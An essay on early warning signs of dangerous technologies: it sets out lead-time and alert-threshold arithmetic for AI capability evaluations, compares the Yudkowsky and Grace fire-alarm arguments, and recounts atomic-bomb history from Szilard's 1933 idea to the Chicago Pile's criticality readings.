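# Early warning signs of dangerous technologies: what past cases show and whether AI capability tests can give enough notice

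## What an early warning is and how lead time is counted

Dangerous technologies have often had weaker forerunners. Physicists ran the first nuclear chain reaction in Chicago in 1942, and the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan less than three years later. Engineers, public-health officials and intelligence services have long tried to use such forerunners as warnings. AI developers and governments now test AI models for lesser abilities in the hope of learning that a more dangerous one is near. A warning sign is useful only if it really indicates the danger and comes early enough for somebody to act on it.

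### Precursors and thresholds

The weaker ability is the *precursor capability*, and the later one it warns of is the *dangerous successor*. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024), a paper from the AI-testing organisation Apollo Research, defines a precursor strictly, as a "but for" skill without which the dangerous act is impossible. A thief who wants to empty a vault needs locksmithing, which requires skill with tools, which in turn requires hand-eye coordination. Pistillo and Stix took the idea from event trees, diagrams that nuclear engineers use to trace the steps that would have to precede an accident.

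Under the strict definition, nobody can do the dangerous thing without the precursor skill, so a missing precursor is reassuring. Finding the precursor is much weaker evidence of danger, since nearly everyone has hand-eye coordination and almost nobody robs vaults. A missing precursor is also reassuring only if the analyst has found every route to the dangerous ability, because a thief who has learned the combination doesn't need locksmithing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, says it is unclear whether precursors will always precede and predict dangerous capabilities in AI. For historical cases, it is safer to define a precursor more loosely, as a weaker ability that *tends* to appear before the dangerous one.

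A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, set in advance, that triggers a stated response. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets it at the level where access to a model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with the tools they already have. Testers look for that level with *dangerous-capability evaluations*, which test whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. The results depend heavily on *elicitation*, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, because testers who put too little effort into it detect the warning sign late or miss it.

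A response that starts only at the capability threshold will be late, so it should start at a lower level, called the *alert threshold*. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) applies this to a hypothetical government-led project, recommending that staff be required to report a capability well before it reaches the level at which its risks become unacceptable.

### The arithmetic of the margin

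*Lead time* runs from the first usable sign to the arrival of the dangerous successor. *Response time* is what people need to notice the sign, decide what to do and put the decision into effect. The *margin* is the difference:

margin = lead time − (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

In an invented example, a precursor appears 12 months before the dangerous ability. The developer tests for the precursor every 6 months and, after detecting it, needs 2 months to decide and 6 months to install safeguards. If a test falls on the day the precursor appears, the developer detects it immediately and the margin is 12 − (0 + 2 + 6) = 4 months. If the precursor appears the day after a test, the developer doesn't detect it for 6 months and the margin is 12 − (6 + 2 + 6) = −2 months. Only the timing of the test differs between the two cases. If the precursor is equally likely to appear at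 any point between tests, the warning comes too late one time in three.

Aircraft engineers have long had this problem with cracks and worn bearings. The UK government's *JAP(D) 100C-22*, a maintenance guide for military equipment, calls the time from the first detectable symptom to the failure the "P-F interval". The P-F interval minus the time between inspections must be long enough for engineers to act. If the interval varies, they must plan for the shortest likely one, and if safety is at stake, the time between inspections must be less than half that length.

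In the invented case, the halving rule is not enough. Testing every 5 months satisfies the rule, but the response takes 8 months after detection, so the worst-case margin is minus 1 month. To avoid a negative margin, the developer has to test at least every 4 months. If the lead time might be 9 months instead of 12, the developer has to test monthly, and if it might be 7, no testing schedule leaves enough time to respond. The remaining option is to shorten the response, for instance by building the safeguards before any sign appears.

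The maintenance consultancy Assetivity, in *Is the PF Interval relevant in the world of big data?*, recommends first deciding how much warning the response needs and then setting the alarm level that gives it. This is sensible, but it requires knowing how much warning each alarm level gives. Engineers learn this for parts such as bearings by running them to failure or close to it. Nobody can do this with a technology whose first failure might be a catastrophe, so lead times for such technologies are mostly guesses from a few dissimilar cases.

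Response times are easier to observe, and institutions add delays that the invented case leaves out. Pistillo and Stix found that developers usually disclosed the results of capability tests only when they released a model, or later. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published the accompanying safety document in August. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) points out that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. A sign that gives five years' notice might therefore go unused for the first three. Some responses to an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download, have to happen before its release, because the developer cannot take the model back afterward.

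### Four kinds of sign

The earliest sign is usually a theoretical argument. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the evidence strongly supported the hypothesis that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer. Researchers discovered the ozone hole nine years later. Such an argument can provide a mechanism and help people decide what to measure, but it seldom includes a date. It is also the easiest kind of sign to dismiss, because nothing has happened yet.

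A measurement can predict when an ability will appear if the relationship between the two is already known. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports an unusually clear example in small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models), using an internal change known to precede a particular ability. Across 80 training runs, the ability appeared after about 1.19 times as many training steps as the change, so a change at step 10,000 meant the ability would appear at around step 11,900. In four evaluations, the forecast range contained the true moment 39 times out of 40. Three of the four were blind, which makes them stronger evidence than a *back-test*, which checks afterwards whether an earlier test would have predicted a later result. The method also gave no false alarms in 33 control runs.

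The word "known" is a limiting condition, because someone must have watched the curve to its end several times before it can be used to date anything. The researchers have not established that their method works on *frontier models*, those at or near the highest general ability of their time, and they cannot yet explain why the ratio holds. Their demand that every early-warning claim include a false-alarm rate along with a lead time still seems right, because a detector that is always on would never miss an event, but its warnings would be useless.

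A demonstration shows that something is possible, but what it implies about the next advance is much less clear. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argues that the 1997 victory of IBM's computer Deep Blue over the world chess champion Garry Kasparov mostly showed that chess was easier than people had thought, although some had expected such a victory to mean that general machine intelligence was closer. He sees a selection effect, in which the first impressive feats that machines achieve will be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. He read AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat champions at the board game Go, differently because its methods looked more general. To draw that distinction, an observer had to look at how the program worked as well as at the result of the match.

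Accidents persuade people whom arguments would not, but they come later than other warning signs, and the public can draw lessons from them that are unrelated to what went wrong. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue by a research group that studies the future of AI, rates past events by harm, relevance and result. The Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979 did harm too small to measure, yet it reinforced a tightening of nuclear regulation that had already begun. Mad cow disease had little to do with genetically modified crops, but European opposition to those crops rose sharply in the years after it. The COVID-19 pandemic killed millions, but the hypothesis that the virus escaped from a laboratory brought no significant change in policy on virus research. These cases suggest that the size of the harm is a poor guide to the size of the response, although AI Impacts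 did not study every entry thoroughly and causes are hard to assign in cases like these.

People also learn little from an accident unless they can trace its cause. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts AI companies' position with NASA's after the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to find the probable cause and fix it, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. The supplement, which argues for halting frontier AI development, contends that AI companies cannot diagnose their models' misbehaviour in nearly as much detail.

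### Warning shots and fire alarms

Writers on AI use several names for such events, and use them loosely. AI Impacts separates three:

- A *warning shot* is a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of human extinction indirectly, by making people more worried about future catastrophes. Large-scale harm is part of the definition.
- A *fire alarm* creates common knowledge that the time to act has come and that acting is socially acceptable. It need not harm anyone.
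- A *warning sign* is any event that raises concern about a risk of this kind, harmful or not.

Other authors do not follow these distinctions. Pistillo and Stix call harmless test results "early warning shots", while *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses "warning shot" to mean a limited disaster. The paper models a race between AI developers and concludes that one such disaster would not slow it, because the cost of a catastrophe falls equally on the leader and the follower and so cancels out when each compares leading with following. This result depends on the model's assumptions, chiefly that the winner takes nearly everything. The paper allows for an exception if the disaster leads governments to change the payoffs, for example through liability rules.

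The fire alarm metaphor comes from Yudkowsky's essay, which starts with a 1968 psychology experiment. Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended to be indifferent. Yudkowsky attributes this more to fear of looking foolish than to doubt about the smoke. He says a ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people leave when they hear one because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

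Yudkowsky then argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-like breadth of ability, will have no such alarm. Even the people closest to an invention misjudge how far off it is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Everyone outside the leading project knows less than the people in it. Researchers also judge the remaining difficulty by the tools they have now, although next year's tools will be better. At one conference, eminent researchers agreed that AGI was far away, and Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive feat they were confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He expects there to be signs that AGI is close, but people will always be able to dispute them, so anyone who waits for agreement will wait until it is too late.

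In the main reply, Grace (2021) argues that fire alarms of this kind hardly exist even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the participant surrounded by calm actors stayed put even though an actual alarm was ringing. Concern normally grows gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. Grace thinks this happened with the ozone layer, recombinant DNA and climate change, and she knows of no single moment of universal agreement in any of these cases. She accepts that fear of looking scared makes people too slow, but denies that it paralyses them.

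Her more useful point for test designers is that people build fire alarms, deciding in advance how much smoke should set off the bell and what everyone must then do. Neither writing such a rule in a calm moment nor following it makes a person look frightened. Capability thresholds are meant to work the same way. But a commenter on *Beyond fire alarms*, the copy of Grace's essay on the forum LessWrong, objected that it is bad news if alarms do not arise naturally, because creating common knowledge takes resources that often nobody provides.

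Yudkowsky and Grace agree on more than their titles suggest, since neither expects an unmistakable warning sign to occur naturally. They disagree about whether institutions act fast enough on ordinary, debatable evidence, and neither essay settles that. Yudkowsky relies on a few striking anecdotes about inventors. Grace uses cases she happened to know, and risks that raised some concern are easier to recall than risks nobody noticed. Progress on the question requires cases with known dates.

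### How to score a past warning

Five questions make such cases comparable:

- What did people know at the time, and when did they learn it?
- Who read the sign correctly before the outcome was known?
- Who had the same evidence and read it wrongly?
- What did anyone do about it?
- Was the action in time?

A *hit* is a correct warning about a real danger, though a hit with a negative margin protects nobody. A *miss* is a danger that arrived after people had ignored, misread or failed to see its sign. The same episode can be a hit for one scientist and a miss for the government that the scientist failed to persuade. A *false alarm* is a warning about a danger that was not real or far smaller than feared. False alarms waste effort and can also make people take later warnings less seriously. Grace recalls fleeing an Oxford dormitory so many times in quick succession that by the last alarm she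 was fairly unconcerned about fire.

Warnings are hardest to assess when people act on them and prevent the predicted harm. Two years after the discovery of the ozone hole, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which set a schedule for phasing out CFCs. If a treaty like that works, the worst of the predicted damage never happens, and a later reader may take the warning for an exaggeration. Telling a sound warning from an exaggerated one then requires evidence of the mechanism that doesn't depend on the disaster happening. For ozone, aircraft measurements showed that the depletion was widespread and associated with CFCs. Without such evidence, it may be impossible to tell whether people prevented the disaster or it was never going to happen.

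Hindsight makes early warnings look clearer than they were. A reader who knows the outcome can tell which of many reports mattered and how to interpret it, but people at the time could not. Yudkowsky observes that people called powered flight decades away both when it was and when it was close, and felt equally confident each time. A fair history therefore has to rely on what people wrote before the event, and it has to count the warnings that came to nothing as well as the ones that came true.

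## The idea of an atomic bomb and who believed it, 1933–1941

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that hopes of getting useful energy from atoms were "moonshine". The remark is now a stock example of an expert dismissing a technology shortly before it arrived, but its wording varies between sources. Europhysics News (2011) gives the common version, in which Rutherford made no exceptions. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) reproduces a version in which he was speaking only of "the means at present at our disposal" and of present knowledge. *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), a short cable from London in the Otago Daily Times, is blunter and reports him as saying that experiments had already disproved the hopes.

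If he did limit the claim, he was right. In 1932 his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei (the dense cores of lithium atoms) by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in a hundred million hit a nucleus. If every proton carried one million electron volts, the experimenters put in roughly six million times as much energy as they got out.

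Rutherford had also been hearing such predictions for thirty years. His former colleague Frederick Soddy wrote in 1903 that the Earth was a storehouse of explosives that might only need a detonator, and H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. Neither could say how to release the energy. Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators at Berkeley, told reporters after the 1933 speech that releasing it was purely a matter of marksmanship. He was right to keep trying, but better aim never turned an accelerator into a power source.

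Although Rutherford has a reputation for scoffing at atomic energy, he hedged in private. Badash and colleagues report that around 1930 he told the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. In a lecture in January 1936, he said that slow neutrons, which proved to be the right thing to watch, opened up new possibilities if anyone could produce them using little energy. That same month, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the remoter the goal of releasing nuclear energy seemed.

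### Szilard's idea and its missing piece

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin soon after the Reichstag fire, read about the speech in London and was bothered by it. He thought of using neutrons, which had been discovered the year before. They have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, those two could trigger two more reactions, then four, then eight. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the energy of a single nucleus must be increased by more than 20 orders of magnitude to be useful, which takes about 70 doublings.

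Szilard applied for a British patent in 1934 and asked for it to be kept secret. He warned the government of explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. Badash and colleagues say he assigned the patent to the Admiralty and AI Impacts says the War Office, but neither department funded any research. The nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that he did not think officials should have listened. The patent depended on a reaction that nobody had observed, and Szilard's guesses about how it might work were mostly wrong. Beryllium, the light metal he favoured, cannot sustain a chain reaction.

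Szilard also failed to persuade physicists. He took Rutherford a two-stage scheme that relied on the same inefficient reactions Rutherford had just dismissed, and later told a friend that Rutherford had thrown him out of his office. In 1935 he proposed to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only among themselves. He predicted that many people would think it premature to act until it was too late. British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting to make money from his patent.

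In late December 1938, after his last promising element had failed, Szilard wrote to the Admiralty asking to withdraw the patent. Two chemists in Berlin had just discovered the reaction he had been looking for.

### Four years of unrecognised fission

Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realizing it. That year Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and detected several new kinds of radioactivity, which they attributed to elements heavier than uranium. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested the same year that the nucleus might be breaking into large pieces, but she offered no proof and had little influence. In four decades of experiments, nobody had seen more than a small fragment come off a nucleus. By 1938 chemists in Berlin and Paris had attempted to identify as many as sixteen sources of the radioactivity, and that year Fermi received a Nobel Prize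 partly for the new elements his group was wrongly thought to have made.

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann identified one of the products of bombarding uranium with neutrons as barium, which is a little over half as heavy as uranium. They were sure of their chemistry but acknowledged in print that a series of coincidences might have misled them. Over Christmas Lise Meitner, who had worked with Hahn until she fled Germany, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split in two. They estimated that each split released about 200 million electron volts, compared with a few electron volts for the most energetic chemical reactions. When Frisch explained this to Bohr, Bohr said he and his colleagues had been fools to miss it.

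The bomb came about eleven years after the first fission in a laboratory, but only about six and a half years after anybody recognised fission. The shorter figure is the lead time, because nobody could act on the sign until someone had interpreted it. The delay may not have been a misfortune, since recognising fission in 1934 would have given every government, including Germany's, four more years to build a weapon before the war ended. Physics World reports that Szilard was later glad he had not begun his search in Britain, because it might have led to Germany getting the bomb first.

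### The same news, read differently

Before the news of fission, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau are known to have thought of a neutron chain reaction. Ord counts three more people who reached the idea independently within about a week of the news: Fermi, by then at Columbia University in New York; Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris; and Robert Oppenheimer at Berkeley. Oppenheimer at first claimed to have proved that fission was impossible. A few hours later a colleague showed him the electrical pulses from splitting uranium. Within minutes he was suggesting that fission should release neutrons, and he was soon talking about bombs.

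Other physicists had the same evidence but did not pursue the idea. Frisch, who had helped explain fission, did not think of a chain reaction until a colleague in Copenhagen suggested it. He then reasoned that it could not happen, because if it could, there would be no uranium ore left in the ground. Physicists at the California Institute of Technology heard the news of fission from Oppenheimer but carried on with their work on light elements. Badash and colleagues attribute this to the group's existing interests.

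Fermi thought a chain reaction was possible but unlikely. In early 1939, after the discovery of fission had supplied a mechanism, Szilard, now also in New York, sent word through the physicist Isidor Rabi that the work should be secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi pressed him, he put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%, an estimate that would have been generous before the discovery of fission. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tells this story straight after Szilard's idea of September 1933, as if one led to the other.

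Szilard later said that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative. For Fermi that meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, and for Szilard it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. They barely disagreed about the physics, but they disagreed about what a one-in-ten chance required them to do. More measurements could have settled that disagreement only by changing their estimate of the chance.

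### The campaign for secrecy

Szilard wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on fission before Germany learned whether a chain reaction would work. Weart reconstructs the campaign from letters and cables in *Scientists with a secret*. It came surprisingly close to succeeding. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that fission might make bombs possible and that he would cable if physicists in New York agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, mentioning his own fission experiments but not secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot-Curie and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

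The physicists at Columbia had found the same thing, and Szilard persuaded them to delay their papers. At the end of March his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a proposal to Halban. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would hold them back while cooperating laboratories exchanged manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, as did the editor of the main American physics journal and a rival group in Washington. Bohr doubted the plan would work but agreed to it. Halban's group in Paris had not yet agreed.

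The French refused to join the pact, and their reasons were decent given what they knew. Joliot-Curie believed in open science. The pact was unprecedented and seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. An American news service had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had announced the French result, so the result seemed to be public already. Like Bohr and Fermi, the French also thought a bomb was many years away.

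Their second paper appeared on 22 April. It estimated between three and four neutrons per fission (the true average is about 2.5), enough to convince many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Governments began to hear about it within days:

- On 24 April Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive.
- By 26 April a British minister was asking the Treasury and the Foreign Office to secure Belgian uranium, after the physicist George Thomson had raised the alarm.
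- On 29 April a conference called by the German education ministry decided to collect all the uranium in Germany. Its head also banned exports.

In the Soviet Union, the physicist Igor Tamm reportedly told students that a bomb could now destroy a city. The French paper was an excellent early warning, but it reached the people who might build a bomb as quickly as the people who feared one.

The second attempt at secrecy worked better. In 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors and persuaded several colleagues to withhold theirs. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit set up a voluntary system in which a committee reviewed American papers on fission before publication. Weart suggests that withholding one result, Fermi's measurement of how carbon absorbs neutrons, might have changed the course of the war, because German scientists later got that measurement wrong and gave up on carbon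 for their reactors. But Ord points out that Soviet scientists published a correct finding on the same subject in an American journal in 1940, and it apparently went unnoticed in the countries that could have used it. Soviet physicists did notice that year that prominent American names had disappeared from the journals, and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb.

### Tons, pounds and dollars

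Even if a chain reaction was possible, a bomb might not be practical. In February 1939 Bohr argued that slow neutrons were splitting only uranium-235, a form that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. It is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it is extremely laborious. The cost of a bomb depended on how much uranium-235 it needed, multiplied by the cost of separating each unit. An analyst who was wrong by a factor of ten on both could be wrong by a factor of a hundred on the total.

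The table compares the main estimates with what happened, using figures from Ord.

| Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Francis Perrin, Paris, May 1939: 44 tons of material | Far less than one ton |
| Bohr, 1939: impossible without turning the United States into a factory | At its peak, 0.4% of US output and 0.2% of the workforce |
| Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, Birmingham, February 1940: "a pound or two" | Many times more |
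| MAUD report, Britain, July 1941: $20 million for the plant | More than 40 times as much |
| MAUD report: $1.4 million in running costs per bomb | About 70 times as much |
| MAUD report: explosion equal to 3,600 tons of TNT | About 13,000 tons |

The estimates in the first and third rows may be for different materials. Ord presents Perrin's figure as an estimate for uranium-235, but Weart says that physicists in Paris then thought of a bomb as tons of ordinary uranium, and that nobody had seriously considered isolating much uranium-235. If Weart is right, Perrin was pessimistic about a bomb made of ordinary uranium. Frisch and Peierls made their advance more by considering nearly pure uranium-235 than by correcting the arithmetic.

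Frisch and Peierls were well informed, but a poll in the summer of 1939 would have recorded both as sceptics. Frisch had argued that a chain reaction was impossible, since otherwise uranium ore would not exist. In June 1939 Peierls hesitated to publish a paper on the amount of uranium a chain reaction would need, but went ahead because he thought a chain reaction in ordinary uranium very unlikely and separating the isotopes improbable. Eight months later the two sent the British government a secret memorandum explaining how a bomb might be practical.

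Bohr's case is different, because his physics was sound. He had identified the rare form of uranium that mattered and saw that separating it would take industry on an enormous scale. But he misjudged what a large country at war could afford. The whole American programme cost about as much as nine days of the country's war spending. Bohr later joked that the size of the factories had proved him right. He was right about the scale, but he had given it as a reason why nobody would build a bomb.

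The MAUD committee, which the British government set up after the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, was too optimistic in 1941, whereas experts in 1939 had been too pessimistic. Its scientists could work out the size of the explosion from physics, and their estimate was within a factor of four. Nobody had built the kind of plant the bomb needed, and they underestimated its cost by a factor of more than 40. The earlier pessimism had held back research. At the outbreak of war Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, thought a bomb could not be made. Lindemann, who usually disagreed with Tizard, had Winston Churchill pass the same opinion to the air minister, and British uranium research nearly stopped. The later optimism made the project easier to approve. Badash and colleagues remark that history might have been different if anyone had foreseen the final bill of two billion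 dollars.

### The report that Briggs filed

By the summer of 1941 British scientists had judged the prospects for an atomic bomb about as well as anyone could without trying to build one. American politicians had been hearing about the idea for two years but had done little. In March 1939 Fermi briefed Navy officers, who were more interested in submarine engines than in explosives. The Navy then offered $1,500 for research.

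Szilard next went to Albert Einstein, who had never heard of a nuclear chain reaction but understood it at once. Their letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, described a bomb that could destroy a port but might be too heavy for an aircraft. They asked only for someone to keep the government informed, help with uranium supplies, and an effort to find private money. The economist Alexander Sachs, who had offered to deliver the letter, waited ten weeks for a good moment. Roosevelt then set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards, and the military gave it $6,000. The committee seldom met. Wellerstein told Grace that by about 1941 the American view was that reactors were probably feasible but bombs were probably too difficult to be worth the effort.

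The MAUD committee reached the opposite conclusion in July 1941 and sent its report to the United States. Briggs filed it away without showing it to his scientists. When no reply came, Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why. He described the results to Lawrence, and the two of them pressed the case in Washington. Wellerstein gives more weight to Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research and took control of the work from Briggs's committee once he was convinced. John Cairncross, a Soviet spy who worked as private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the report in September 1941. According to Ord, the Soviet government had the British findings at about the same time as American scientists, perhaps slightly earlier.

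After Oliphant's visit, people who could commit money had read the physics that was already in Briggs's files. Full American commitment came in September 1942, three years and eight months after the first publication on fission. Building the bomb then took less time, just under three years. An early start did not guarantee success. Germany held its first meeting within a week of the French paper and had the only military office devoted to fission when the war began, but it never built a bomb.

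### Szilard as a prophet

In popular accounts, Szilard foresaw the bomb, warned the world and set the Manhattan Project in motion. Physics World, for example, says that the letter to Roosevelt eventually led to the project. Grace tested this story in a 2015 case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI wanted to know whether anyone had ever predicted a disruptive technology years ahead and reduced its danger. MIRI's *New report* summarises her findings and cautions that nobody had separately vetted them.

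Szilard correctly predicted the chain reaction, the enormous power of a bomb based on it and the part such a weapon might play in the conflict with Germany, but his actions achieved much less. Grace could not establish whether he meant the 1934 patent to hide the idea or to bring it to the military's attention, and it did neither. She found that the letter led to the Briggs committee, but did not establish that the committee caused the later acceleration. Wellerstein doubts that the bomb would have come much earlier or later without the letter, since other parts of the government were already looking into fission and the decisive push came from Britain. He concedes that this is speculative.

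Szilard's best claim to success was his push for secrecy. According to MIRI, Grace concluded that his efforts probably slowed the German programme in expectation, though the programme fell so far behind for other reasons that the delay may not have mattered. MIRI also describes the effort as largely over once Joliot-Curie published, but that understates it, because American physicists withheld a lot of research in 1940. Wellerstein considers the habit of secrecy Szilard's most important legacy, because the government later took over the physicists' system of reviewing papers.

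The early idea did give Szilard a head start. He had spent five years thinking about chain reactions when the news of fission came, and he knew immediately which measurement mattered. Wellerstein calls him half crank and half visionary, which seems fair for 1934, when a sensible official would have had no good way to tell whether his idea was sound.

His warning also had two parts. He was right that an atomic bomb could be built, but the warning about a German bomb turned out to be a false alarm, although nobody outside Germany could have known that in 1939. The warning about Germany did the most to persuade physicists and governments to act, and fear of a German bomb was a main reason why Britain and the United States started the work that produced the atomic bomb.

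## The Chicago Pile and the weapons that followed, 1942–1949

When the United States committed to building a bomb in September 1942, nobody had yet produced a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. That autumn, in a squash court under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground, Fermi's group stacked graphite bricks and lumps of uranium into what they called a pile. On 2 December it sustained a chain reaction, making it the first nuclear reactor. It is also probably the clearest case of people measuring their own approach to a dangerous threshold, because the builders took readings every night and used them to calculate where the threshold lay.

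### Multiplication and critical size

The *multiplication factor*, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation of a chain reaction divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, holds steady if k is exactly 1, and grows if k is above 1.

Uranium gives off a few neutrons by itself, so even a pile too small to sustain a chain reaction contains some. Each starts a short chain. If each neutron produces k new ones on average, the chain in the simplest case contains an average of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons. That is 10 neutrons when k is 0.9, 100 when k is 0.99 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. The neutron count therefore climbs steeply as a pile nears the threshold of k = 1, and a detector can register the climb while the pile is still harmless.

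The value of k depends partly on the pile's size. Some neutrons escape through the surface before they meet any uranium, and a larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons this way. The *critical size* is the size at which k reaches 1. Impure materials absorb so many neutrons that no size is large enough. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, calls the search for pure graphite and uranium probably the greatest single difficulty of the work.

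The group first built thirty smaller piles, none big enough to sustain a reaction, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982). To measure k, they put a neutron source at the bottom of some of these piles and recorded how quickly the neutrons thinned out with height. A slower decline meant better materials. From this the physicists calculated that k in an infinitely large pile would be about 1.03 or 1.04 with uranium oxide, depending on the graphite, and 1.07 with uranium metal. They had only about six tons of the metal, so they put it near the centre of the full-size pile, which they planned as a rough sphere of about 75 layers.

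### The nightly readings

Every night during construction, the builders left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile. Neutrons make indium radioactive, so the foil's activity the next morning showed how many neutrons had been there.

The activity, A, rises towards infinity as k approaches 1, which makes it hard to predict the critical size from a plot of A. Fermi therefore used the ratio R²/A, where R is the pile's radius. If k for an infinitely large pile were exactly 1, the activity at the centre of a real pile would grow in proportion to R², and the ratio would stay constant as the pile grew. With better materials, the activity grows faster and the ratio falls, reaching zero at the critical size, where the activity is theoretically infinite. Fermi plotted the ratio against the number of layers and extended the curve to zero to find the critical layer. Because the unfinished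 pile wasn't a sphere, he used an "effective radius" that allowed for its shape.

These are his readings:

| Layer | Activity A (counts per minute) | Effective radius R (cm) | R²/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 128 | 390 |
| 19 | 78 | 158 | 320 |
| 23 | 119 | 187 | 294 |
| 25 | 148 | 200 | 270 |
| 29 | 221 | 225 | 229 |
| 33 | 345 | 248 | 178 |
| 36 | 470 | 265 | 149 |
| 41 | 850 | 288 | 98 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 308 | 70 |
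| 47 | 1,940 | 317 | 52 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 332 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 344 | 9.5 |
| 57 | grows without limit | 356 | – |

The ratio reaches zero at about layer 56, and forecasts of that point improved as the pile grew. A straight line through the readings at layers 15 and 29 reaches zero at layer 49. A line through layers 29 and 41 gives layer 50, one through 41 and 51 gives layer 54, and one through 51 and 54 gives layer 56. The early forecasts were six or seven layers too early, which was the safe direction, because the curve flattened towards the end. If it had steepened, the builders would have thought they had several layers left when they did not.

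They also had an alert threshold. Well before layer 56, they slid strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into slots in the pile. Any one strip could hold k below 1. Once a day they carefully removed the strips to check how close k was to 1.

Fermi dates the construction to October and November, while the Department of Energy says work on the main pile began in November. These dates imply that the crews averaged roughly one or two layers a day, so the reading at layer 41 came perhaps a week or two before the pile went critical. That was plenty of notice for the builders, because the pile grew only when they added to it and they could stop at any layer. An outsider worried about someone else's pile would have had only that week or two to respond.

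### An error in the design and a minute to react

The physicists' forecast from the small piles was less accurate. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, the pile went critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for. Fermi concluded that the small piles had made k look 0.003 or 0.004 lower than it was. On his figures, that error would raise the predicted critical radius from 355 cm to about 367 cm, a difference of only a few layers. Most of the gap seems to have been deliberate. The designers had even built the pile inside a square balloon so that they could pump out the air, which absorbs some neutrons, but they never needed to.

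But the estimates were conservative only about whether the pile would work. They overstated how many layers it needed, which made them unsafe. Anyone who had relied on the design and skipped the nightly readings would have passed the threshold with almost a quarter of the layers still to add.

The crews stopped at layer 57, about one layer past the critical point. With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006. If every neutron appeared at the instant of fission, a generation in a graphite pile would last about a thousandth of a second, and even that excess would double the reaction in little more than a second. But a small share of neutrons, fewer than one in a hundred, come from the fragments of split atoms seconds or minutes after the fission. As long as k exceeds 1 by less than the share of these *delayed neutrons*, the reaction cannot grow without them, so their delay slows its growth.

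The reaction in Fermi's pile took about a minute to double. With the last cadmium strip only one centimetre past the critical position, it took about four hours to grow appreciably. The safety rods took about two seconds to drop in, which left a comfortable margin, but only close to the critical threshold. If the crews had finished the sphere as planned and then removed all the cadmium, the multiplication factor k would have been higher and the reaction would have grown faster.

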